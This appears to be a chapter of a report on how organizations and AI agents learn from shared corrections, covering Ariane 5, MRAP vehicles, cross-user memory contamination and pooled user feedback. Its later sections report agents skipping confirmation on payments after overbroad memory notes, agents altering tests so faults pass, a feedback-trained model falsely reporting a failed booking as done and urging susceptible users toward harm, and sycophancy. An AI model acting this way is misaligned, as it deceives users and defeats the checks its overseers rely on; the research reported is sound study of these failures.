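Case histories tend to overrepresent dramatic failures, because nobody investigates an accident that a lesson prevented. Statistical studies avoid some of this bias by following many organizations over time.

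In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai analyzed attempts to launch rockets into orbit from 1957 to 2004 to estimate how an organization's past successes and failures affected its chance of a failed launch. Failures improved later performance more than successes did, and the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. NASA's managers had asked for more lessons from successful projects. Such lessons may well be useful, but this result suggests that they should not displace lessons from failures.

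In *Learning from Complexity*, Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They compared airlines whose earlier mishaps had similar causes with airlines whose mishaps had varied ones. Varied causes led to fewer accidents later, apparently because they made it harder to settle for a simple explanation such as pilot error. This mainly benefited specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from the experience of others and from general improvements in technology. So the same shared report may be more useful to one organization than to another, even when both are passenger airlines under the same regulations.

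In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino examined about 6,500 heart operations by 71 surgeons who were learning a new procedure. The surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. One possible reason is that people readily blame bad luck for their own failures and are more willing to see an error in somebody else's. If so, later users may sometimes learn more from a correction than the person whose work went wrong.

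Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple (1995) followed 36 pizza stores belonging to 10 franchisees. Stores benefited from the experience of others with the same owner, for example through phone calls and meetings, but not from that of stores with different owners, even though they all sold the same products under the same brand. The stores also lost roughly half of what they had learned within a month, and high staff turnover may have contributed.

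None of these studies assigned lessons to organizations at random. An airline that has just had an accident also attracts regulators, journalists and new managers, any of whom might make it safer. The studies also measure experience rather than the use of databases. They support the general claim that organizations can learn from other people's failures, but they don't show that a written record is a good way to do it.

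### What distinguished the lessons that people used

In several of these cases, the lessons people used had been screened first. INPO's specialists spared plants from reading about every minor event. At the car maker Ford, which GAO chose as one of its models for NASA, managers trusted the database of good practices because experts had checked the entries for accuracy. NASA screened its lessons too, but most managers still didn't find them useful. Its reviewers asked whether a lesson was fit to publish, which is less useful to the reader than INPO's question of which plants need to act on it.

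Making someone responsible for lessons seems to have mattered more. Ford had an engineer at every plant who received new practices and entered the plant's own. It also required each plant to raise productivity by 5% a year, which gave managers a reason to look for ideas. The US Department of Energy had a lessons coordinator at each site and sent automatic alerts by email. At Babcock & Wilcox, a correct and urgent warning stalled because no one was responsible for resolving it. GAO picked its examples for their reputation, so those examples can't show how many companies did the same things and failed.

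In the clearest successes, organizations put lessons where people would encounter them without looking. The Army's observers in Haiti turned lessons into training, and aviation regulators can make a repair compulsory through an airworthiness directive. This also makes a bad lesson harder to avoid, so turning a lesson into training or a rule calls for stronger evidence than adding it to a database. NASA's plan to promote only the top 5% of lessons to standards and training is therefore sensible.

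### What agents would change

Automatic retrieval would remove several of NASA's difficulties. More than a quarter of the managers learned about NASA's system from an auditor, whereas an agent would already be connected to the shared memory, and software can search 2,100 documents in seconds. Collecting lessons would also be easier, because the agent can record a correction during the work without asking a busy user to write a report or admit a mistake publicly.

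Operators of AI agents could also measure how lessons are used, which NASA failed to do. NASA would have had to ask its managers to keep records by hand, but an agent's logs can record when it retrieved a lesson and what it did next. An operator could compare the outcomes with those of similar tasks in which no agent saw the lesson, and remove entries that make no difference or do harm.

Automatic retrieval doesn't fix lessons that are out of date or never made clear where they apply, and agents are less likely than NASA's managers to ignore them. Suppose that agents applied every lesson they retrieved, that only a quarter of those lessons helped, as many of the managers found, and that the rest did harm. By the earlier formula, sharing would be worthwhile only if the benefit of each helpful lesson was more than three times the harm from each of the others. Many irrelevant lessons would be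 harmless in practice, which lowers that threshold, but an operator can't assume that all of them would be.

A better search engine would not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island either. If agents advising the operators had retrieved both Dunn's memo and the standard advice about the pressurizer, they would have had opposite instructions from two credible sources. To choose between them, an engineer had to work out when it was safe to stop the pumps. Babcock & Wilcox employed people who could have done that in 1978, but retrieving the documents would not have assigned any of them to do it.

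## Corrections applied where they do not hold

A correction to an AI agent, like the rule about the pressurizer at Three Mile Island, can be sound in one situation and harmful in another. A user gives an honest correction that is right for their own work, but an agent stores it without the conditions that made it right. An agent working for somebody else then applies it where those conditions don't hold. The resulting harm to the later user is called cross-user contamination.

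*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can overgeneralize what it has learned. It makes a writing error if it writes a note that covers situations where the original remark does not hold, and a reading error if it applies a note to situations the note does not cover.

Suppose the note recording the clerk's signature rule doesn't limit it to one firm, and an agent follows the note exactly. The agent will wrongly hold up large orders from firms without the rule, so its error rate on large orders will rise from zero to the share that come from those firms. If the note does say "at this firm" and the agent still holds up another firm's orders, the agent has misapplied the note, and a more careful note would not have helped.

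### Ariane 5's first flight

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement for the main computer. Before lift-off, one of its functions aligns the measuring platform by working out which way is down and which way is north. This calculation assumes the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless in flight. The function still kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

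Earlier Ariane rockets had a good reason for this. The reference system switched to flight mode 9 seconds before the end of the countdown. If controllers halted the countdown just after that, the ground equipment needed time to take back full control. Keeping the alignment function running for 50 seconds covered this period, so controllers could restart the countdown without a new alignment. A new alignment took at least 45 minutes and could make them miss a short launch window. They used the feature once, in 1989.

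Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but its developers kept it "for commonality reasons". The board presumed they thought it unwise to make unnecessary changes to software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The alignment function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, the value stayed well below this limit. Ariane 5 accelerated faster and took a different path, on which horizontal velocity built up five times as quickly. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the value exceeded the limit and the conversion failed.

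The specification required the reference system's computer to shut down after any such error, and its backup had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason. The system then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke up.

The engineers had considered the conversion when they checked every operation that could cause this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that these three values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

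No Ariane 4 flight contradicted that reasoning. But the inquiry board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against an actual rocket's path, and the source code contained no justification for leaving the variables unprotected. The software worked on Ariane 4 for years, but those successful flights did not reveal which conditions it depended on.

Testing could have revealed the problem, but the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the requirements for the reference system, so nobody tested the system against it. In 1992 they also decided to simulate the complete flight with software models instead of the real units, partly because they already considered the units fully qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the reference system's software in a simulation with the real flight path and reproduced the failure.

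### Armored vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan

US forces in Iraq found that Humvees, their standard light vehicles, gave too little protection against roadside bombs. In February 2005 Marine commanders asked for better-protected vehicles. The Marine Corps chose Humvees with extra armor, but over the next 18 months commanders kept asking for something stronger. In 2007 the Department of Defense began buying large numbers of mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs. These generally have a V-shaped hull to protect the people inside from explosions underneath, and the versions bought for Iraq weighed 14 to 24 tons.

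The evidence suggests this was the right lesson for Iraq. *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (Feickert, 2008), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the Pentagon's casualty rates as 6% for MRAPs, 15% for the Army's main battle tank and 22% for Humvees with extra armor. Seven people inside MRAPs had died in more than 150 attacks. The comparison is rough, because the vehicles did different jobs and may have faced different bombs, but the difference between MRAPs and Humvees is large.

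*Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan 2009), testimony on behalf of GAO, reports that the Army's evaluators rated every version survivable, and effective with limitations that included size, weight and mobility. The more than 300 soldiers surveyed also saw limitations, though they were satisfied overall. They thought MRAPs well suited to supply convoys, raids and clearing bombs from roads, but poorly suited to patrols in cramped urban areas and extensive off-road driving.

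The Marines had found similar limits in Iraq. On November 30, 2007, they cut their MRAP order from 3,700 vehicles to about 2,300. One of their six reasons was that MRAPs could not operate off-road, in confined areas or across most bridges. Some units in Iraq wanted to keep their Humvees because they were faster and more mobile.

Bombs were a growing danger to troops in Afghanistan too. According to Feickert's 2009 edition of the report, they caused 16 US and coalition casualties there in March 2007. In March 2009 they killed 19 soldiers and wounded 56. But Afghanistan had poor roads and extreme terrain, and in September 2008 commanders asked for a lighter, more agile vehicle with at least the same protection.

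The result was the MRAP All-Terrain Vehicle, or M-ATV, which weighed about 12 tons. The first ones reached Afghanistan in December 2009, 15 months after the request. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) puts the cost of 8,104 of them at $12.5 billion and reports that they performed well in testing and early use.

Meanwhile, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 edition, 14,749 MRAPs had been delivered to Afghanistan by July 2011, of which 6,980 were M-ATVs. Many of the other, older vehicles were not in use because they were too heavy for some Afghan roads and could not cross rough country well enough. The report raises the question of why the military had shipped them at all, and mentions a suggestion that it did so for symbolic reasons.

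The lesson from Iraq was still useful in Afghanistan. The Pentagon's program office estimated that MRAPs had saved 30,000 lives there, compared with 10,000 in Iraq, though some experts thought these figures too high. Troops in both countries needed protection from explosions under their vehicles, but the assumption that roads and bridges could bear the weight of that protection did not hold in Afghanistan.

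Some lessons about buying the vehicles did not depend on the terrain, and these carried over well. GAO credits the M-ATV's quick delivery partly to practices from the earlier program, such as choosing designs that needed no new technology. The manufacturer also prepared the wiring for radios and other equipment on the production line, which avoided the rewiring that had delayed earlier MRAPs.

The Marines adapted the original solution in another way, by fitting older MRAPs with a new suspension at a reported $160,000 per vehicle. They considered buying fewer M-ATVs as a result. If a correction fails in a new setting because of one unsuitable feature, changing that feature may take less work than starting again.

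Insurgents in Afghanistan then built larger bombs, casualties in M-ATVs rose, and the Pentagon added armor to the vehicles. The 2011 report warns that the extra weight could make them less mobile, which would undermine the main reason for buying them. So a correction can go out of date even in the place where people learned it.

### Cross-user contamination in AI agents

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same failure occurs when several people share an AI agent. In their example, a user asks an agent to count last year's patients. The agent takes "last year" to mean the calendar year and correctly answers 0. Another user asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and stores the exchange. When a third user asks the original question without explanation, the agent applies the stored meaning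 and wrongly answers 2.

Yang and colleagues divide these failures into three types:

- In **semantic contamination**, the agent adopts another user's meaning for a term. One user wanted microbiology cultures counted as lab tests for a clinical dashboard. A later user who asked for the five most frequent lab tests got a list that included them.
- In **transformation contamination**, the agent changes a result in the way another user wanted. One user asked for hospital visits as "zero" or "nonzero". A later user who needed the number of visits by a different patient got "nonzero" instead of 1.
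- In **procedural contamination**, the agent adopts another user's way of doing the work. One user agreed that messages containing links should not count towards people's activity because they were usually automated. The agent then left out such messages when a later user asked for a ranking by total messages.

The researchers wrote 34 of these local instructions, which they call source conventions. Nine were semantic, 15 were transformations and 10 were procedural. They used 25 of them with EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about hospital records by writing database code. Of these, 11 applied to MIMIC-III and 14 to eICU, two critical-care research databases. They used the other nine in a simulated workspace on Slack, a team messaging program.

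The two systems share information differently. EHRAgent stores each earlier question with background knowledge and the code that answered it. For a new question, it retrieves the four most similar entries and uses them as examples. The Slack agent has access to the full history of everyone's conversations with it.

For each convention, the researchers chose up to three related tasks from existing test sets, keeping only those the agent completed correctly without the convention in its memory. They then added the earlier user's exchange to its memory and ran each task three times. They could therefore reasonably attribute any new failure to what the agent had stored.

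The stored exchange changed the result in 60% of runs on MIMIC-III, 71% on eICU and 57% on Slack. The researchers then repeated the test, this time using a model to clean each exchange before storing it. The model kept the main task and removed local meanings, formats and procedures. If it could not safely separate the task from these local details, it stored nothing. The table gives contamination rates before and after cleaning.

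| | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning worked well on Slack because the shared history was only text, so once the model deleted a convention, the agent could no longer copy it. In EHRAgent, the model removed the convention from the stored question but left it in the code.

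In one case, a user asked for the absolute value of the change in a patient's respiration, and EHRAgent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaning step removed the request for an absolute value but kept the code. When a later user asked for the change between the first and last readings, the agent copied the code and answered 26, when the correct answer was −1.

Cleaning reduced procedural contamination very little in the two clinical databases, partly because procedures are hard to remove from code. A procedure can determine which tables the code combines, in what order, and how it counts the results, so no single line contains it. A rounding rule, by contrast, may occupy a single function that a program could find and delete.

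The agent also seems to copy more when the work is harder. Cleaning nearly eliminated transformation contamination on eICU but left most of it on MIMIC-III, although the conventions were similar. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of its questions require the agent to combine at least three. Yang and colleagues suggest that such code is harder for the agent to write from scratch, so it relies more on the stored example.

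Many users would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Before cleaning, 98% of the failures on eICU were confident wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, the more complicated database, 59% were wrong answers. Contaminated code was more likely to crash there, which at least alerted the user. Given the contamination rates, the agent silently gave a wrong answer in about 69% of all runs on eICU and 35% on MIMIC-III.

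These rates don't show how often contamination happens in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the conventions by hand and paired them with similar questions. EHRAgent's memory held only five entries, and the agent retrieved four of them, so the harmful entry was very likely to reach the later task. In a large memory, many other entries could be retrieved instead.

The samples were also small. On Slack, for example, each type had only three conventions, so one unusual convention could greatly change a percentage. The Slack test counted a run as contaminated if the agent's behavior reflected the earlier convention, so the count includes some mild effects. One later user received a summary with an unwanted "Action item" line. Another wanted to post a survey in the channel with the most members, but the agent chose one that reached half as many people.

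The experiment also doesn't show whether sharing was worthwhile overall. The agent could already complete every later task correctly, so a stored correction could only make the results worse. A fleet would also include users whom the correction helped. The experiment does show that an honest user can cause errors for others just by explaining what they want.

### Tests on newer models

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models might be better at recognizing when a stored instruction belongs to someone else, but the evidence so far is not reassuring.

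Hu and colleagues tested sharing between users with four newer models, including DeepSeek v4-flash and Gemini 3 Flash. In one arrangement, agents could retrieve other users' preferences as well as shared advice on how to do tasks. Each preference had a label showing whose it was, and the agents had instructions not to treat other users' preferences as binding. In another, agents shared the advice but could retrieve only their own user's preferences. All four models scored higher in the second arrangement on a test of whether agents followed coding requirements, by 1.3 to 7.6 points out of 100.

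The researchers also examined failed outputs and found agents applying other people's preferences despite the labels and instructions. They looked only at failures, so this doesn't show how often agents ignored the labels overall, but it does show that an agent may apply a preference to the wrong person even when the preference is labeled with the person it belongs to. *PiSAs*, a test of privacy in shared systems by Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), also found that leading models could not reliably restrict information to the users entitled to it.

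Liang and colleagues tested stronger models, mostly from Anthropic's Claude family, but studied memories that stayed with one user. Agents first did routine coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user said something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

The agents then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, including payments. In each task, asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 went ahead without checking in less than 1% of runs. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%.

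Much of the problem arose when the agents wrote their notes. The researchers used a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. They found that 93% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. In one note, the agent wrote that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions, and ended with "Just proceed." The agent left out that the user had been talking about a minor chore.

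The two models still acted without checking in 10% to 60% of runs when they had the full original conversation instead of a note. The conversation contained everything the user had said, so these errors came from misreading it. How broad a note appeared also did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely, so reviewing the text of notes would miss some of the risk.

Keeping the original conversation helped much more in another experiment. Agents first repaired outdated software tests, which was right because the software was correct. They then worked on cases where the test was correct and the software was faulty, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. In 82% of runs with its own notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with about 1% of runs with the full conversation and 3% with no memory. In their notes,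 the agents recorded how to make the tests pass but often left out why changing them had been appropriate.

More capable models did not reliably avoid the problem. On a separate set of coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, the notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in the experiment, barely changed, from 18% to 19%. Liang and colleagues designed their high-stakes tasks to reveal harmful effects, so these rates are not forecasts for everyday work either. Sharing the permission notes across a fleet would add another mistake, because it would apply one user's permission to skip a check to users who never gave it.

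Agents can lose track of when a lesson applies, whether it came from a user's remark or their own experience. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated science laboratory whose memory recommended a lighter, fire or oven for changing the state of a substance. These work for melting or boiling, but not for freezing. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents applying what they remember about one person to other people or to a group decision. It also describes old memories that still influence answers after the agent has recognized a newer one.

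### What people could have written down

The Ariane 4 engineers could have left a useful warning without foreseeing Ariane 5. They could have written that the reference system would shut down if the horizontal bias exceeded the 16-bit limit, and that they were relying on the rocket's flight path to keep it within that limit. Anyone planning a rocket with a different path could then have checked whether the bias would still fit.

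The inquiry board wanted to make this kind of declaration mandatory for critical equipment. It also recommended identifying the hidden assumptions in all flight software and including flight paths in requirements and tests. The declaration and these checks are both necessary, because a recorded limit helps only if somebody compares it with the new conditions. The board also asked that the documents justifying the code receive as much attention as the code.

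The case of the armored vehicles is different because people had already recorded the relevant conditions. About ten months before commanders in Afghanistan asked for a lighter vehicle, the Marines wrote that they needed fewer MRAPs in Iraq because the vehicles could not operate off-road or cross most bridges. Planners for Afghanistan could have used this information to start work on a lighter version sooner or to send fewer of the heavy ones.

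A better record could not have solved the whole problem. Troops needed protection before the lighter vehicle existed, and a heavy MRAP may still have been the best choice on roads that could bear its weight. An absolute rule against MRAPs in Afghanistan would have removed that option. Engineers could record the size of explosion that the vehicles had withstood in tests, but nobody in 2007 could have known how large the insurgents' bombs would be in 2011.

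In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the stored entries often included a condition limiting where a rule applied. The user who wanted microbiology cultures counted as lab tests began the instruction with "For our clinical dashboard". Before cleaning, EHRAgent kept those words in its memory beside the code, but it still applied the rule to other users. Cleaning removed the words and left the code, so a reviewer would have had less reason to suspect that the code contained a local rule.

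The user who defined "last year" could have added that the definition was only for that question. But people usually don't know how strangers will phrase their requests, and they have little reason to think about that while doing their own work. The agent can more easily notice that a definition differs from the usual one and ask whether it applies to the whole team. Its software can also record the user, task and database automatically.

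Software can then use this information to decide what the agent sees. Like a separate memory store for each firm, this works even if the agent reads conditions poorly. In their web-browsing experiment, Hu and colleagues compared a search that prioritized experience from the same website with one that considered only how similar the entries were. With one of the models, agents using the first method completed more steps correctly at every number of entries tested. Yang and colleagues also suggest having the agent write new code from a cleaned description of the task, so that it would not copy a rule hidden in the old code.

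Sometimes an agent can replace a local value with an instruction to look it up. Hu and colleagues' system removes such values from shared advice and specifies which of its own user's preferences the agent should consult. In the clerk's case, the shared entry could be an instruction to check whether the firm requires a signature and above what amount. An agent at another firm could then learn that signature limits exist without adopting the clerk's limit of 500. This works only if that firm has recorded its rule or somebody there knows it.

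Other conditions become clear only through use. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system in which each memory lists when agents should and should not use it. A model compares these conditions with what the agent could observe before it acted. If the memory did not fit, the model can identify a new situation in which agents should avoid it. Evidence that the memory helped can later widen the situations in which agents should use it.

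*Always-On Agents* proposes that an agent first writing a correction to shared memory may keep or narrow the correction's scope but should never silently widen it. An agent that followed this principle would store the signature rule as applying only to the clerk's firm and leave any wider use to a separate decision. If a user gave permission to skip a check, the agent would also have to store the limits on that permission.

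An agent can take this caution too far. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* also lists memories that are too specific to help with new tasks. If an agent applied the clerk's remark about tax only when the firm, supplier and invoice number all matched, it would never use the remark again. The agent can still record those details without requiring each one to match, so that somebody can compare them when similar corrections arrive from other firms and suppliers.

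## Personal preferences in pooled feedback

Recording the firm and supplier with a factual correction helps limit where it is applied, but a preference usually belongs to one person. An invoice can show whether the clerk is right about tax, but not how long answers should be, and a colleague who wants three paragraphs isn't wrong.

A thumbs-down doesn't show this difference. Suppose the clerk gives one to a three-paragraph answer that contains a wrong total. The company running the agent can't tell whether the clerk objected to the length, the total or both. If it blames the length, the agent will give shorter answers but keep making the same mistake.

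The timing of ratings also distorts them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots in commercial use, reports that users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. Models trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favored long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training their chatbot directly on these predictions and used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

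Ratings still contain useful information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) examines people's first day with Meta's AI assistant. People whose share of thumbs-up ratings was 10 percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, while the same increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. The researchers trained on "Love" reactions, which predicted continued use better than thumbs-up did. But users tended to give "Love" reactions to encouraging answers, so training on them also teaches the assistant to be encouraging.

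### Majorities, averages and Borda counts

Suppose a company tries a chattier style for its agent. The style is worth 1 to each of the 70% of users who enjoy it and costs each of the other 30% a loss of 10, perhaps because they miss figures buried in the chat. If everyone rates it honestly, 70% of the ratings are favorable. The average effect on a user is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3.

The company sees a clear majority in favor of a change that does more harm than good. Under the formula for spreading a correction, the style would be worth giving to everyone only if it suited more than 10/11 of users, or about 91%.

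Preference training often starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Software gives each answer a score, so that the answers people tend to choose score higher, and the model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove what these scores mean when users differ in ways that the data do not record, which they call hidden context. The scores rank answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen user prefers it to another possible answer. With *n* possible answers, it can be written as

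*B*(*a*) = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ P(*a* preferred to *b*),

where the sum runs over every other answer *b*.

The software adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted share of wins matches its actual share. A higher score always predicts more wins, so the answers end up in the same order by score as by wins.

The majority's choice comes first when there are only two answers, which is why the chatty style would win, but the majority's choice may not come first when there are three. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers, then medium, then long, and the other 40% prefer medium, then long, then short. A short answer beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its Borda count is 0.6. A medium answer beats a short one in 40% of comparisons and a long one in all of them, so its count is 0.7. Training would favor medium answers even though most users prefer short ones. This is arguably a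 good compromise, since nobody ranks medium answers last.

The bigger problem is that a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, and a thumbs-up has the same limitation. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but some poorer students miss information they need to afford college. The researchers prove that no method can always use comparisons alone to work out which answer has the highest average benefit, even with unlimited data.

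Ignoring how strongly users feel is not always a fault. If users' differences are independent random noise that affects every answer alike, the ranking generally matches the average benefit. Giving extra weight to the strongest preferences could also serve people whose preferences are extreme and dangerous. Borda counts already give users a reason to exaggerate, because someone who mildly prefers short answers can gain influence by misreporting how the other answers compare. A group could coordinate to do the same.

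An operator can at least detect that users are judging by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Some comparisons in their dataset rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the model was not told which was which. It explained 89% of the variation in scores when trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77% when trained on the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 53% when trained on both. The drop shows that the ratings depend on something the data doesn't record, though an operator still has to find out what it is.

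### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

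Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen cases where a user's stored memories added to the sycophancy, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's evaluations before its release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later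 called "the wrong call".

The A/B test could not have settled the matter, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them in a test, whether or not its advice is good. The testers' impressions, though vague, were the only evidence that did not depend on what pleased users in the moment.

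OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday, April 27, was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI promised users more control, such as a choice of default personalities, because one default could not suit everyone.

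OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures, so the contribution of the ratings is uncertain. Pooling different people's tastes is also only part of the problem. One person can enjoy flattery today and regret the resulting decision next month, so an agent trained on that person's ratings alone could go wrong in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if people reward answers that accept their premises, the scoring software learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the model agree more. The paper proposes keeping the model as close as possible to the usual result of training without letting it become more sycophantic than it was before that training.

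### Models trained on simulated users

Researchers had already produced worse behavior in simulations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. In most of their tests, the same model simulated the user and rated each response on a 10-point scale. The researchers used the best- and worst-rated conversations as good and bad training examples, then repeated the process with the updated model.

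In one test, the model had to book something for a user, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another test, simulated users described harmful urges, such as taking drugs again, and rated the model highly for supporting those urges. The model learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

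Few real users would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second test with only 2% of users responding this way. The model could read a short description of each user, and it learned to encourage the susceptible 2% while giving the rest suitable advice. The researchers then gave the trained model a message from a man who had shouted at his staff and his wife, pairing it with two different descriptions of him. The model offered to help him find the causes of his anger when the description made him sound independent, but advised him to assert his dominance when it made him sound gullible.

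Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed this behavior: with 2% of users susceptible, the model scored about the same as before training. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations helped in some tests, but in the booking test the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them.

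The experiment used a small model that is now old, and the descriptions made susceptible users easy to recognize. It shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often that happens in real products. Cursor has since found its coding model gaming rewards based on real users' behavior, though in much milder ways.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model can't tell which users want flattery. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, in conversations with simulated users, using each user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from 0 to 50%.

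They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged half of the posters to be in the wrong. Before training, the model cleared 34% of those posters. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, but it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in validation-seekers' share of the user pool.

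Asking for honesty hardly helped. In the runs with about 25% or 50% validation-seekers, the model cleared at-fault posters 13 percentage points more often than before training, and 11 points more often when they asked to be told if they were wrong. It also cleared more of the posters who were not at fault, so it could still tell the two groups apart as well as before.

A minority's taste can spread through pooled feedback, even though comparisons favor broadly popular answers. This may be partly because the model rarely challenged anyone during training, so users who would have valued a challenge had few chances to reward one.

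Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the model that could see what each user wanted. These versions sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters who were at fault. Telling the model what each user wanted protected most users from the minority's taste, but its judgments matched the facts no better than before training. The researchers tested small models with simulated users, so the effect on a large commercial model could be weaker or stronger.

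### Preferences that persist in memory

A preference can also pass between agents through shared memory, without any change to the model. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had a model write four answers to each question and kept the one rated highest by an evaluator that favored length. Liu put these answers in one memory store and answers chosen by a neutral evaluator in another. A second agent then worked on new tasks with each store in turn.

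With an older DeepSeek model, the second agent behaved differently depending on which store it used. Liu measured a distance of 13.2 between the two sets of results, where zero would mean no difference. Similar comparisons elsewhere in the study gave 6.8 and 9.7, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Having a model summarize the stored answers reduced the effect by 84%, probably because summaries shorten long text.

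Two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no effect, although Liu ran the test only once with Claude. A preference for answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs, even with the older model. Preferences that are only implicit in stored examples may therefore be becoming less of a problem. Written preferences are a greater concern, because Hu and colleagues saw newer models apply other people's preferences even when labels showed whose they were.

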